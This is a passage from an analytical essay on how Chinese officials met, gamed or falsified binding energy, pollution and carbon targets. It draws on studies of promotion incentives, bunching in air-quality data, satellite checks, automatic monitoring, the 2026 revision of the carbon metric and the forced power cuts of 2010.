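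As the year goes on, there is less time for luck to change the outcome, so σ shrinks. By December an official who is slightly behind has a very strong reason to do something drastic, while one who is far behind has almost no reason to. In the China Policy digest, Dong Xiucheng, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, warns that some regions may resort to production cuts or sudden emission reductions.

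Officials who can no longer meet one control indicator have another reason to relax on the other four, because those can no longer change their grade. The drafters reduced this effect a little by allowing public praise for a province that does outstandingly well on a single indicator and adding a written criticism for each one missed.

The results of the 2006–2010 plan look much as one would expect if provinces were aiming for a pass mark. Jin and colleagues list each province's target and the cut it reported. The provinces are sorted below by how far their reported cuts were from their targets.

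| Reported cut compared with target | Provinces |
|---|---|
| Short of the target | 1 (Xinjiang) |
| On target, or ahead by less than 0.1 point | 9 |
| Ahead by 0.1 to 0.5 point | 14 |
| Ahead by 0.5 to 1 point | 5 |
| Ahead by more than 1 point | 2 (Hubei and Beijing) |

Liaoning and Zhejiang had to cut energy intensity by 20 per cent over five years, and each reported 20.01. Shanghai reported exactly 20. Twenty-three provinces finished within half a point above their targets and none within half a point below, which is very unlikely unless officials were aiming to just meet them. The table does not show how they did it. Some may have stopped saving energy once they had met their targets, some may have shut factories in the final weeks, and some may have adjusted the figures. The targets had also changed, and Jilin's cut of 22.04 per cent would have missed its original target.

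### Do careers follow results?

The bunching suggests that provincial leaders cared about passing, but it does not show that the result affected their careers. Most research on Chinese officials' promotions has looked at economic growth, which is easier to compare across places and decades than energy saving.

Much of this research starts from *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which followed 254 Party secretaries and governors in 28 provinces from 1979 to 1995 and recorded whether each one was promoted, stayed at the same level or left office. Leaders of faster-growing provinces were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. When average growth was one standard deviation higher, the chance of promotion was about a third higher than usual and the chance of losing the post about 30 per cent lower. Average growth over a leader's tenure mattered more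 than growth in any single year. If superiors treated binding targets in the same way, leaders would have a reason to make a steady effort throughout a posting, though not beyond it.

*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) came to the opposite conclusion about growth. The study estimated the rank of Central Committee members after each Party congress from 1982 to 2002. The Party does not list full members in order of importance, but it does list non-voting alternate members by the number of votes they received. The study combined this ordering with the posts that members held to estimate everyone's rank. It found no evidence at any congress that strong growth led to a higher rank. Education, ties to top leaders and the revenue a province collected did lead to a higher rank.

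Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, compared provincial, city and county leaders between 1999 and 2007 and found that the link between growth and promotion was stronger at the lower levels. They argue that top leaders have more to fear from an ambitious provincial leader than from a county chief, and therefore weigh loyalty more heavily near the top and promote on results further down. This would reconcile much of the disagreement, since Shih and his co-authors studied the elite.

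Fewer studies look at environmental results, and they disagree too. Zheng, Kahn and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives for China's Urban Mayors to Mitigate Pollution Externalities*, examined 86 cities and found signs that mayors with better environmental results had better chances of promotion. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Incentives and Outcomes*, found that city leaders who spent more on transport infrastructure were more likely to be promoted, while spending on the environment brought no such advantage. Both findings could be true if superiors reward a measurable drop in pollution but not the spending behind it. Mayors would then have little reason to pay for projects with slow results.

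Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, studied birth control, which was a veto target long before energy was. Mayors who reported lower birth rates were more likely to be promoted. But the connection disappeared when the researchers estimated births from later census data, which the mayors could not have altered. This suggests that superiors rewarded results but could see only the reported ones, so they did not pick out the mayors who had enforced the policy best. This is the most worrying of these findings for anyone who wants to use targets to select good officials.

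### Why the studies disagree

Besides the level of government, patronage explains part of the disagreement. *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2015) found that growth improved a provincial leader's chances of promotion mainly when that leader had once worked with a current member of the top leadership. If so, a study that tests whether connections or growth matters will get a result that depends on how many of its officials have patrons. Patronage can also create a false link between growth and promotion. If a powerful patron arranges for a favourite to run a province that is already growing fast, the favourite's later promotion will look like a reward for growth.

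Researchers also have to decide what counts as a promotion. A governor who becomes Party secretary of the same province gains power but keeps the same formal rank. A leader who moves to the provincial legislature may be retiring with honour or may have lost a political fight. Because there are only a few hundred leaders and far fewer promotions, recoding a handful of cases can change a result. Su, Tao and colleagues (2012), in *Local Officials' Incentives and China's Economic Growth*, re-examined provincial leaders' careers and found no reliable link between promotion and growth. Michael Wiebe (2024), in *Replicating the Literature on Prefecture-Level Meritocratic Promotion in China*, reached a similar conclusion about studies of city leaders. His work weakens the idea that results matter more at lower levels of government, although it leaves open what happens in counties.

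The evidence that good results earn promotion is mixed for growth and thin for energy and pollution. It is weakest for provincial leaders, to whom the 2026 carbon measures apply.

### Why a veto may work anyway

Officials may still fear a veto even if good results do little for their careers. Unlike a promotion contest, a veto does not reward the best performer, so a mayor who beats the energy target by five points gains little over one who beats it by 0.1 points. A study that looks for a steady rise in promotions as results improve could find none, even if every mayor who failed lost all chance of promotion.

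Failures are also too rare for researchers to learn much from them. Suppose that 290 of 300 mayors meet their target and a tenth of those are promoted, while none of the ten who miss it are. Even if the veto had no effect and those ten had the same one-in-ten chance of promotion, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none of them were promoted (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so a researcher could not tell whether the veto mattered. The better the threat of a veto works, the fewer failures there are to study, so we would expect weak statistical evidence whether the veto is effective or empty.

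Failing a target also hurts officials in ways unrelated to promotion. Under the 2007 rules, a province that failed lost central approval for new energy-intensive projects, which reduced investment and tax revenue even for leaders who would never have been promoted. A leader with a strong patron may not need good results to advance, but rivals can use a published failure against that leader. Officials also respond to the penalties they expect, which may be harsher than the ones they actually face.

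Scoring officials on a target doesn't help if they expect the centre to back down. The centre was lenient towards Xinjiang and Jilin in the 2006–2010 plan, so leaders elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that a province struggling badly enough would get special treatment. In 2018, by contrast, the centre publicly reported that Xinjiang, Liaoning and Ningxia had failed the assessment for 2017.

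## Measuring the result and catching false figures

The threat of failing an assessment works only if a province that misses its target has to report the miss. Often the people who would suffer from a bad figure also produce it. City environmental bureaus ran the air monitors that helped decide their mayors' grades, and until about 2012 nobody validated the readings they sent to Beijing. Power stations measure the sulphur dioxide in their own chimneys. Companies tell local officials how much energy they have used, and many officials have no way to check. Even the central government measures its own performance, because its statistics bureau calculates the figure that shows whether the country has met its carbon target.

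**Gaming** means improving a measured figure without making the improvement it is meant to show. Chinese officials and companies have done this by altering or withholding readings, working only where an instrument would register the result, and changing what an indicator includes. Falsifying readings is illegal, and it is a form of **concealment** when it hides a failure. Working near the instrument or changing a definition can be legal, so outsiders have to look for signs other than lawbreaking.

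### Turning a bad day into a blue-sky day

The best-studied false figures are for city air quality. From 2006 to 2010, the environment ministry's yearly assessment gave cities up to 20 points for air quality, based on their number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was no higher than 100. A city earned all 20 points if more than 85 per cent of its days qualified, none if fewer than 30 per cent did, and a proportional score in between. Within that range, each additional blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. Chen, Jin and colleagues report in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* that a city could also become a "national environmental protection model city" only if at least 80 per cent of its days qualified, a threshold the government raised to 85 per cent in 2007.

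The index used the worst of three pollutants, which on about three-quarters of the days that failed was PM10, particles up to ten micrometres wide. An index of 100 corresponded to 150 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre. Officials could bring a day below that limit without inventing a number, because the rules required only 12 valid hours of PM10 data out of 24. Suppose the air held 130 micrograms for half the day and 200 for the other half, an average of 165. If the bureau discarded eight of the 200-microgram hours as equipment faults, the remaining 16 hours would average 147.5, and the city would gain a blue-sky day.

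### How a bunching test works

A single reading of 149 proves nothing, since some days really do end at 149. Thousands of readings together can show whether too many do. The test has four steps:

1. Collect a city's daily readings over many years and count the days in narrow bands, such as 140–145, 145–150 and 150–155 micrograms.
2. Draw a smooth curve through the counts below the line and a separate one through the counts above it.
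3. Extend both curves to the line and compare their heights there. In honest data they should roughly meet, because a day is about as likely to end at 151 as at 149.
4. Work out how big a gap chance alone could produce, and flag the city if the actual gap is bigger.

The size of the gap is

$$\theta=\ln f^{+}-\ln f^{-}$$

where *f*⁺ is the height of the curve just above the line and *f*⁻ the height just below it. A negative θ means that days are missing above the line and piled up beneath it.

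A simplified case shows how sensitive the test is. Suppose 100 days in ten years fell in the two bands next to the line. If each day was equally likely to fall on either side, about 50 should be below. If officials move nine days from above the line to below it, 59 are below and 41 above, and θ is ln(41/59), or about −0.36. Chance would put 59 or more days below the line only about 4 per cent of the time. The real test uses curves because days usually become rarer as pollution rises, so the two bands would not be quite equal even if no one altered the figures.

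A city that shuts factories when the air is bad can honestly bring many days below 150, and its chart will show a hump there. But pollution also depends on the weather, so officials can't reliably land at 149 and avoid 151, and the hump should slope away gradually on both sides. A sudden step at exactly 150 suggests that somebody changed the numbers after the air was measured. This reasoning is much weaker for the provinces' energy results of 2006–2010, which showed a similar step at their targets. Provincial officials could watch their energy figures during the year and stop or speed up as needed, so real effort could also have produced that step.

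In *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Ghanem and Zhang ran the test on confidential daily data from 113 cities for 2001–2010 and found suspicious PM10 readings in about half of them. Their 2013 draft gives the number as 61 cities, 55 per cent of those tested, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. At the significance level they used, they could expect to flag five or six cities by chance. They found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day qualified, so officials had little to gain by changing those readings.

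The test required the confidential data because the formula that converts sulphur dioxide into points on the published index changes at 100, so even accurate sulphur readings would produce a step in the index there. Earlier work had relied on the index, so its findings were open to that objection.

Ghanem and Zhang also paired cities in the same province with similar geography and compared their reported pollution on days with similar weather. They used visibility as a rough check on air quality, since weather stations record it and their staff have no stake in a mayor's evaluation. Suspicious reporting was more likely on clear days with little wind, when residents are less likely to question a good reading and the wind does not blow the pollution away.

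These results are strong evidence that many cities altered data near the line, but they give little indication of how much pollution went unreported. If officials took 20 micrograms off every reading, the whole curve would shift left without a step. The test can find cheating only when people are trying to meet a particular number. It therefore also suits accident deaths, where each province had a yearly ceiling.

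### Checking chimneys from space

Researchers can catch the other kind of falsehood by using a second source of data that the reporter cannot alter. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) used NASA satellite readings of sulphur dioxide. From 1 July 2014, existing coal plants in most of the country had to keep the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys below 200 milligrams per cubic metre, down from 400. In heavily polluted and populous "key regions", the limit fell to 50. Plants measured the concentration with automatic instruments and uploaded hourly results to public websites.

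The researchers collected these results from 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai. On average, reported concentrations fell by about 14 per cent after the deadline. A satellite picks up sulphur from every source in an area, so for the comparison the researchers kept only 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres. The table gives the estimated changes in log points. Small changes in log points are close to percentages, but a fall of 51 log points is about 40 per cent.

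| New limit | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg (most regions) | −33 | −21 |
| 50 mg (key regions) | −51 | 0 |

Where the limit was moderate, both the plants' reports and the satellite showed a clear fall. In the key regions, plants reported an even larger fall, but the satellite recorded no change. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. If the satellite had picked up the same proportion of the reported fall as elsewhere, it would have shown a drop of about 33 points, which is outside the margin of error of about 20 points around zero. However, the key-region estimate rests on 190 monthly readings from a handful of plants.

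Karplus and colleagues looked for other causes. Higher emissions from nearby factories outside the power sector could have hidden a real fall at the plants, but those factories did not emit more after the deadline. Plants sometimes stopped reporting, for 19 days on average, and said their pollution controls were not working properly. After such a gap, the reported results were much better in key regions but hardly changed elsewhere. Managers may have falsified readings or moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, in which case every published reading would have been true.

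Cheating was still far from universal. In key regions, the share of hours in which plants reported meeting the limit fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 50 per cent once the stricter rule applied, so many plants were reporting their own violations. They had little incentive to be honest, because penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. If inspectors imposed only the penalty for false data, a manager who expected to break the limit could do better by lying, even with a high risk of being caught.

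### What automatic monitoring changed

After the United States embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles in 2008, many residents stopped trusting the official figures. The central government responded with a national network that sends air readings directly to Beijing and the public as monitors record them. Cities joined in three waves between 2012 and November 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) uses the exact date on which each of 123 cities joined. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so a sudden change in a city's reported PM10 on that date would have to come from the reporting.

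Reported PM10 jumped at the switch by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level recorded afterwards. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from American consulates did not change. The increase was larger, 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that switched on the deadline set by the central government, which had less room to choose a date that might hide the jump. Reported levels were still 24 to 32 per cent higher over the following year, compared with cities that had not yet switched.

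This distortion is much larger than the bunching test could have revealed. If officials had taken ten micrograms off one day in ten, the yearly average would have been only one microgram too low. An average gap of 35 micrograms means they lowered or left out bad readings on many days, including days far from the cutoff. The two studies cover different years, so officials may also have become less honest over time, perhaps because the pressure on them grew.

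Estimates for 74 cities showed a clear jump in reported pollution in 33 of them, and in 12 the jump was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air were more likely to have under-reported. Ranking officials by the old figures would therefore have overrated the mayors of the cities with the worst problems, whom the central government most needed to identify.

After automation the bunching at the cut-offs disappeared. Monthly readings also varied about 42 per cent more, as one would expect if staff had previously been smoothing out the worst days. The new rules required 20 valid hours for a daily average instead of 12, so the bureau in the earlier example could discard only four bad hours, and the day would average 158 and fail. Greenstone and colleagues found that the stricter rule could not explain the jump in the figures.

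The public had been making decisions based on the false figures too. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent. News coverage of pollution increased at the same time, so some of the increase in searches would have happened anyway.

Automation worked so well on city air because local officials lost control of the data as soon as the instruments produced them, and because the centre could compare neighbouring stations and investigate any that disagreed. The power plants' monitors were also automatic, but the plants ran them and decided when to report a breakdown. So it matters who controls an automatic monitor. Even in the air network, officials can interfere with an instrument's surroundings. Chinese media have reported workers spraying water in front of air monitors, although Greenstone and colleagues think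 this may be less common than selective reporting was. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth reported that in 2015, after the last wave of automation, the environment ministry announced a two-year investigation and said that some local officials had tampered with or invented air data.

Several binding targets, such as a province's energy use, the schooling of its workers and its grain capacity, cannot be measured with an instrument the way air pollution can. Staff have to work out these figures from company reports, surveys and estimates. The central government can send inspectors or outside auditors to check them, but only afterwards and only in some places.

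### Cleaner rivers above the monitor

An accurate reading from an instrument protected against tampering can still mislead if officials do their work only where the instrument is. River monitoring is an especially clear example because a station can detect waste from a factory just upstream but not from one just downstream. In the 1990s the environment ministry built stations along the main rivers for scientific purposes, choosing the sites mostly for the depth, width and speed of the water. From 2003 it set water quality targets for these stations, and the readings began to affect officials' careers.

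He, Wang and Zhang, in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared factories just upstream of the monitoring stations with those just downstream between 2000 and 2007. The two groups should have been similar, because hydrologists chose the sites long before the readings affected anyone's career. Yet upstream factories in polluting industries emitted over 57 per cent less organic pollution, measured by the oxygen needed to break it down. Their productivity (output from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials) was over 24 per cent lower. They spent more on treatment equipment and cleaner processes, which raise costs without raising output.

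The productivity gap did not exist before 2003, and non-polluting industries never had one. Local governments charged the upstream factories more in pollution fees even though they polluted less, which is hard to explain unless officials were targeting them. The gap He and colleagues found also depended on the age of the city's Party secretary. By an informal rule, city leaders cannot expect promotion once they reach 57. The gap was large under secretaries younger than 56, and small and statistically insignificant under older ones. This is some of the best evidence that environmental results influence officials who want promotion. It shows that those officials believed cleaner water would help them, but it does not show whether superiors actually promoted them for it.

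The gap was larger at automatic stations than at those where technicians took samples by hand. Officials who could no longer adjust the readings apparently had to make real cuts in pollution, but they made them where the station would register them. Better instruments therefore reduced the falsifying of data but gave officials more reason to concentrate cuts where they would be measured.

Some of the improvement was real. The average reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, although this overstates the improvement in the rivers between stations. The country's industrial emissions of organic pollution fell by about 28 per cent between 2000 and 2007, and people living near the upstream factories got cleaner water. But factories on one stretch of river paid for expensive treatment while similar factories a few kilometres away did much less, so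 the country probably paid more than it had to for the same total cut. According to estimates by He and colleagues, a 10 per cent cut in organic pollution lowered productivity in polluting industries by at least 2 per cent.

Officials can choose when, as well as where, to cut pollution in order to improve monitor readings. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018), a conference presentation of the same research, reproduces an internal order from a city government in December 2017. The city ordered a list of polluting companies to shut temporarily and tied the length of the closure to readings at three monitoring stations.

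### Changing what counts

Local officials usually cannot change how an indicator is defined, but the central government can, and has done so for both energy intensity and carbon intensity.

When the statistics bureau calculates energy intensity, it now leaves out energy from non-fossil sources and fossil fuel used as a raw material, as when a factory turns coal into plastic. Patel dates the change to 2023 and Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, to 2024. There is a sensible case for the change, since coal used as an ingredient is not burned and the old ratio counted wind power the same way as coal. The official figure for 2025, a fall of 5.1 per cent reported in Xinhua's *China's CO2 emissions per 10,000 yuan of GDP down 5% in 2025* (2026), uses the narrower definition.

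The new definition can also improve the result without any extra energy saving. Suppose a province uses 100 units of fossil energy, seven of them as raw material. Five years later it uses 120, including 16 as raw material, and its GDP has grown by 30 per cent. Under the old definition, its energy intensity has fallen by 7.7 per cent (120/130 ≈ 0.923). Under the new one, which leaves out the raw material, energy use has risen only from 93 to 104, and intensity has fallen by 14 per cent. Myllyvirta argues that the exclusion also gave provinces a major incentive to expand the chemical industry.

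The change to the carbon figure caused a bigger argument, because it came just as a binding target fell due. The 2021 plan required an 18 per cent cut in carbon intensity over five years. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that the goal had become "more challenging", and blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions. The official yearly figures added up to a cut of only 12.4 per cent, but in March 2026 the new plan reported a cut of 17.7 per cent.

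Between those two statements the government had changed which emissions it counted. The old measure covered fossil fuels, whether a company burned them or used them as raw material. According to a footnote in the statistics bureau's February 2026 report, the new one covers "energy activities and industrial production". This adds industrial processes such as cement-making, which releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel. The property slump had reduced cement output by about 30 per cent since 2020, so including its process emissions made the five-year cut look larger.

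The difference matters for total emissions, which equal GDP multiplied by carbon intensity. GDP grew by about 29 per cent over the five years. If intensity fell by 12.4 per cent, emissions rose by about 13 per cent (1.29 × 0.876 ≈ 1.13), but if it fell by 17.7 per cent, they rose by only about 6 per cent (1.29 × 0.823 ≈ 1.06). Myllyvirta and Schäpe, in *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, accuse the government of meeting the target "by revising past data rather than ramping up efforts".

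Myllyvirta then tried to work out how much of the difference the wider scope could explain, using his own slightly different totals.

| Change in emissions, 2020–2025 | Million tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|
| Rise under the old measure | 1,430 |
| Lower cement output | −300 |
| Carbon that stays in plastics and other products | −100 |
| More plastic burned as waste, more metal production | +60 |
| Rise he would expect under the new measure (rounded) | about 1,070 |
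| Rise implied by the official 17.7 per cent | 690 |
| Unexplained | about 380 |

He suggests that the new measure either omits some emissions or relies on incomplete monitoring, probably in the chemical industry. China's own emissions inventories partly support this. From 2018 to 2021, reported emissions from chemical processes rose 13 per cent, while the use of fossil fuel as a raw material rose 29 per cent.

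The government has not published its method in detail. The NDRC and the environment ministry had not yet responded to requests for comment when The Standard's *China's new carbon metrics erased half of emissions growth* reported the criticism in May 2026. According to Bloomberg's *China Sets Cautious Climate Target as Carbon Deadline Looms* (2026), the government insists its strategy will still meet China's 2030 pledge on carbon intensity.

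Three analysts at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a think tank, defend the measure more fully in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They argue that the main carbon target previously left out emissions from industrial processes, such as the carbon dioxide limestone gives off in cement-making, and that provinces now have to control them. If cement production recovers, the extra emissions will count. They add that China will report on its international pledge through a separate national inventory, so a domestic indicator cannot make that pledge easier to meet, and that outsiders who estimate emissions from GDP and intensity figures are bound to make errors.

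Both sides conclude that China would have clearly missed the target as it stood in 2021, since the institute's own estimate under the old measure is a cut of 13 to 15 per cent. The defenders also accept that the timing makes the result look better and that the government should publish more data. But they dispute whether the change makes the 2030 pledge easier to meet, and whether outsiders can reliably infer emissions from intensity figures. Their caution about inferring emissions is fair, since Myllyvirta had to estimate several of the items in his calculation. Their argument about control is convincing for cement but less so for chemicals made from coal. They say the old measure already covered fossil fuels used as raw materials, so the new one can hardly be stricter on them.

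Both could be right about different periods, since a wider measure may be better for 2026–2030 and still be a poor way to judge a target that the government set on a narrower one. When statisticians change a definition, the usual remedy is to publish figures under both versions for the same years, so that readers can separate the effect of the new method from real changes. The government did not do so here. Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculate that the new 17 per cent target allows emissions to grow by 3 to 6 per cent by 2030, whereas without the revision they would have had to fall by 2 per cent.

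Outsiders had reproduced the old official figures from published data on fuel and GDP, so they could test how much of the revision came from the wider scope. China's next transparency report to the United Nations, due by the end of 2026, should give more detail on the method.

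## The rush to the deadline: the power cuts of 2010 and 2021

An official who is behind on a target can shut factories until the period ends, which lowers the figure without any falsified data. Chinese local governments did this on a large scale in 2010, the last year of the plan that set the 20 per cent energy target, and again in 2021.

### How China fell behind

Most provinces were close to schedule two years before the rush of 2010, although the rush looks like the result of years of delay. The National Development and Reform Commission's *2008 Energy-saving target and results by province* (2009) lists 11 provinces that had completed more than 60 per cent of their five-year cuts by the end of 2008, when 60 per cent of the time had passed. Four of the 11, Zhejiang, Jiangsu, Hebei and Guangxi, restricted power to factories in 2010.

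In response to the global financial crisis, the central government launched a stimulus worth 4 trillion yuan ($586 billion at the time). Much of it went into infrastructure, which needs steel and cement, and both take a lot of energy to make. Some local governments added to energy use by offering heavy industry cheaper electricity, as China Daily's *Power cuts call for energy efficiency* (2010) points out. In February 2010 the statistics bureau announced that energy intensity had fallen by only 2.2 per cent in 2009, the smallest improvement since 2006 according to Lelyveld's *Downturn Hurt Green Efforts*. In the first quarter of 2010 energy intensity was 3.2 per cent higher than a year earlier.

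The State Council warned in late April that the country was still far from its goal, with eight months left. In May the premier, Wen Jiabao, promised to use an "iron hand". The NDRC then ended cheap electricity for large users in some regions and raised prices for makers of aluminium, steel and cement. In August the government ordered 2,087 steel mills, cement works and other factories to close, and it sent inspectors to 18 provinces, according to AP's *China Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets*.

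### How much was left to do

Press reports in 2010 differed on how much China had cut its energy intensity by the end of 2009. Some gave 14.4 per cent and others 15.6, because the statistics bureau kept revising its figures. The yearly falls below come from Energia.gr's *China revises 2006-2009 energy intensity reduction levels*, and the totals are those falls compounded.

| Year | Earlier figure | Revised figure, July 2010 |
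|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1.79% | 2.74% |
| 2007 | 3.66% | 5.04% |
| 2008 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 2009 | 2.2% | 3.61% |
| Four years together | 11.7% | 15.6% |

The figure of 14.4 per cent mixes the two columns. It combines the bureau's revised fall of 12.45 per cent through 2008, reported in Xinhua's *China's unit GDP energy consumption cut revised to 5.2%* (2009), with its first estimate of 2.2 per cent for 2009. China Daily's *Bigger, greener* (2010) attributes the last revision to faster GDP growth in 2009, 9.1 per cent instead of 8.7, mostly from services. But that explains less than a third of the change for 2009, so the bureau must also have lowered its estimate of that year's growth in energy use, from about 6.3 to 5.2 per cent.

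If intensity has already fallen by a fraction *a*, the cut still needed to reach 20 per cent is

$$1-\frac{0.80}{1-a}$$

With *a* at 0.144, China needed a cut of about 6.5 per cent in 2010. The July revision of *a* to 0.156 lowered that to 5.2 per cent, a fifth less, without saving any energy. The lower figure was still more than the 4.4 per cent a year that equal annual cuts would have required.

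Half of 2010 had also gone by then, and intensity had risen by 0.09 per cent in those six months. If the two halves of the year were of equal size, intensity had to fall by about 10 per cent in the second half to achieve a fall of 5.2 per cent for the whole year. Wang (2010), in *Unparalleled Diesel Shortage in China*, an article in a chemical trade magazine, gives only 4.48 per cent, which understates the required fall by more than half because it comes from subtracting one percentage from another. Intensity had not fallen by much more than 5 per cent in any year of the plan.

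### Switching off the factories

Zhejiang and Jiangsu began cutting power to factories in the summer. In Jiangsu, makers of phones and computers had to shut for five days every two weeks. Zhejiang had improved its energy intensity by less than 1 per cent in the first half of the year, against a full-year target of 3.2 per cent. In September the city of Handan, in Hebei, cut power to dozens of steel, coal and coke plants. Tangshan, also in Hebei, set production limits for its 30 plants and threatened to cut off power and water to any that exceeded them. A steelworks in Guangxi stopped several lines for a month and expected to lose 300,000 tonnes of output.

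The provincial figures show the effect. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on Energy Consumption per Unit of GDP by Region* (2010) gives the change in each province's energy intensity over the first half of the year, and the bureau's November communiqué gives it over the first three quarters. The last column estimates the change in the third quarter alone, assuming quarters of equal size.

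| Province | First half | First three quarters | Third quarter alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | +0.08% | −2.55% | −8% |
| Zhejiang | −0.97% | −2.96% | −7% |
| Hebei | −1.35% | −2.96% | −6% |
| Guangxi | +3.57% | +0.44% | −6% |
| Shanghai | −0.53% | −1.01% | −2% |
| Beijing | −2.40% | −2.05% | −1% |

The four provinces with well-reported cuts improved several times faster in that quarter than the two big cities. The power cuts probably do not explain the whole difference, because heavy industry was already recovering in the third quarter of 2009, which gave industrial provinces an easier baseline to improve on.

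Shutting a steelworks for a month lowers a province's energy intensity because steel uses more energy per yuan of output than most other products. The steelworks becomes no more efficient, and energy intensity rises again when it restarts. A province can therefore game its target while reporting accurate data. Jin and colleagues call the forced power cuts illegal.

### Twenty-two hours in Anping

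Anping is a county in Hebei with thousands of small factories that make wire mesh. Its target for 2010 was a cut of 6.6 per cent, but by June it had achieved only 0.9 per cent, according to Shine's *Big power cuts ordered*. To catch up, it would have needed a cut of about 12 per cent in the second half. In late August the county government began cutting power to each area in turn for 22 hours out of every three days, and planned to continue until the end of the year.

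The cuts ran from nine in the evening until seven the next evening and covered homes, shops, schools and streets as well as factories. Watts reported in the Guardian article *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* that at least two hospitals and one set of traffic lights lost power. A doctor at the People's Hospital said it had been notified of a 14-hour cut every four days, which the authorities then changed to every two. The water pumps stopped too, so people could not flush their toilets, and farmers had trouble irrigating their fields. The county had told residents to stock up on candles. Its officials admitted to reporters that even the full plan would not meet the quota.

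Measuring energy intensity as energy used per unit of GDP gives officials a reason to cut power to homes as well as factories. Suppose a county uses 100 units of energy to produce a GDP of 100. Its factories use 80 units and produce 70 of the GDP, its shops and offices use 10 and produce 30, and its homes use 10 and add nothing to GDP. If the county shuts its factories for a tenth of the year, energy use falls to 92 and GDP to 93, so intensity improves by 1.1 per cent. If it cuts power to its homes for a tenth of the year instead, energy use falls to 99 and GDP stays at 100, so intensity improves by almost as much, 1 per cent. There is no evidence that Anping's officials reasoned this way, and they switched off factories and homes alike. But a leader with targets for both growth and energy would lose the least output by cutting power to homes.

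Residents complained, the press picked up the story, and the NDRC reprimanded the county. Hebei's government ordered that every home have power. On 9 September, as Zhengzhou Evening News (2010) reported, the county apologised to the public, and its deputy head, Shi Yuehui, conceded that the plan had been simple-minded. Public anger reached the centre within about two weeks, much faster than any yearly assessment could have, because officials cannot hide a blackout from the people living through it.

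Anping was the extreme case, but Xie Zhenhua, a vice-chairman of the NDRC, said that six or seven provinces had done wrong, for example by cutting power arbitrarily (Lelyveld, *China Cuts to Save Energy*). The central government ordered a halt. Yet in November factories in Jiaxing, in Zhejiang, still had no power at least two days a week, and in Hefei, the capital of Anhui, lifts in most office blocks did not stop below the fourth floor. *Mad for energy saving city loses winter* (Yap, 2011) describes how a large power plant in Linzhou, in Henan, had to stop running at the end of December to meet the target. The plant was the main source of heat for the city's two main heating companies, and 3,500 households lost their heating as temperatures fell to minus ten degrees. By then, senior officials had announced that the country had more or less reached its goal.

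### The diesel generators

Factories with orders to fill turned to diesel generators. A wire manufacturer in Anping bought its own, and a local generator shop did good business. By November, enough factories were using generators to help cause a national diesel shortage. Orders and sales of the leading models tripled between September and October, according to research by the oil refiner Sinopec cited in UPI (2010). China Daily's *Blackout policy sparks diesel shortage* (2010) reported that more than 2,000 private filling stations in southern China had closed for lack of fuel. In Jiaxing, a Sinopec manager estimated that companies needed over 1,000 tonnes of diesel a month to get through the power cuts.

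Economic Observer's *Power Cuts Trigger Diesel Shortage in Parts of China* (2010) directly blames the energy restrictions for the shortage. Wang also cites the rise in diesel demand every fourth quarter and price controls, which had cut refiners' profits so far that some reduced output from July or August, just before the usual maintenance season.

Small generators tend to be less efficient than power stations and closer to where people live, so the switch wasted fuel and probably worsened city air. The International Energy Agency estimated the extra demand at 70,000 barrels a day. From October to December, that comes to about 1.3 million tonnes of coal equivalent, or 0.04 per cent of the 3.25 billion tonnes that China used in 2010. Even if statisticians had missed all of it, the national energy figure would barely have changed. The effect could have been far larger in a single county where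 generators replaced much of the lost supply.

Research on an earlier shortage suggests that large companies respond differently. *Costly Blackouts?* (Fisher-Vanden, Mansur and Wang, 2012) studied about 32,000 energy-intensive enterprises between 1999 and 2004, when fast growth and controlled prices left much of the country short of electricity. It measured scarcity by how close each regional grid's coal-fired plants were to full capacity. As scarcity worsened, companies spent less on energy and more on materials, which suggests that they were buying parts they had previously made. Their production costs rose by 2 to 20 per cent over the period, depending on the method of calculation. Their own emissions fell by up to 11 per cent, but their suppliers' emissions probably rose.

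The study found no increase in self-generation, which seems to contradict the events of 2010. But its sample contained only very large energy users, which may have found it too expensive to generate enough power. It also covered only the first years of the shortage, when companies may have been waiting to see whether it would last. A wire workshop facing penalties for late delivery is in a different position. The study's main finding is also relevant to energy targets. If a factory in Jiangsu stops making a part and buys it from another province, Jiangsu's energy intensity improves, the other province's may worsen, and the country may save no energy.

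### What the 19.1 per cent shows

Energy intensity officially fell by 19.1 per cent in 2006–2010. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Achievements of Energy Conservation Targets by Region* (2011), which the NDRC co-signed, counts this as meeting the binding target of around 20 per cent, while a State Council notice of August 2011 describes the target as "basically" achieved. A province that missed its yearly target as narrowly would have failed under the 2007 rules.

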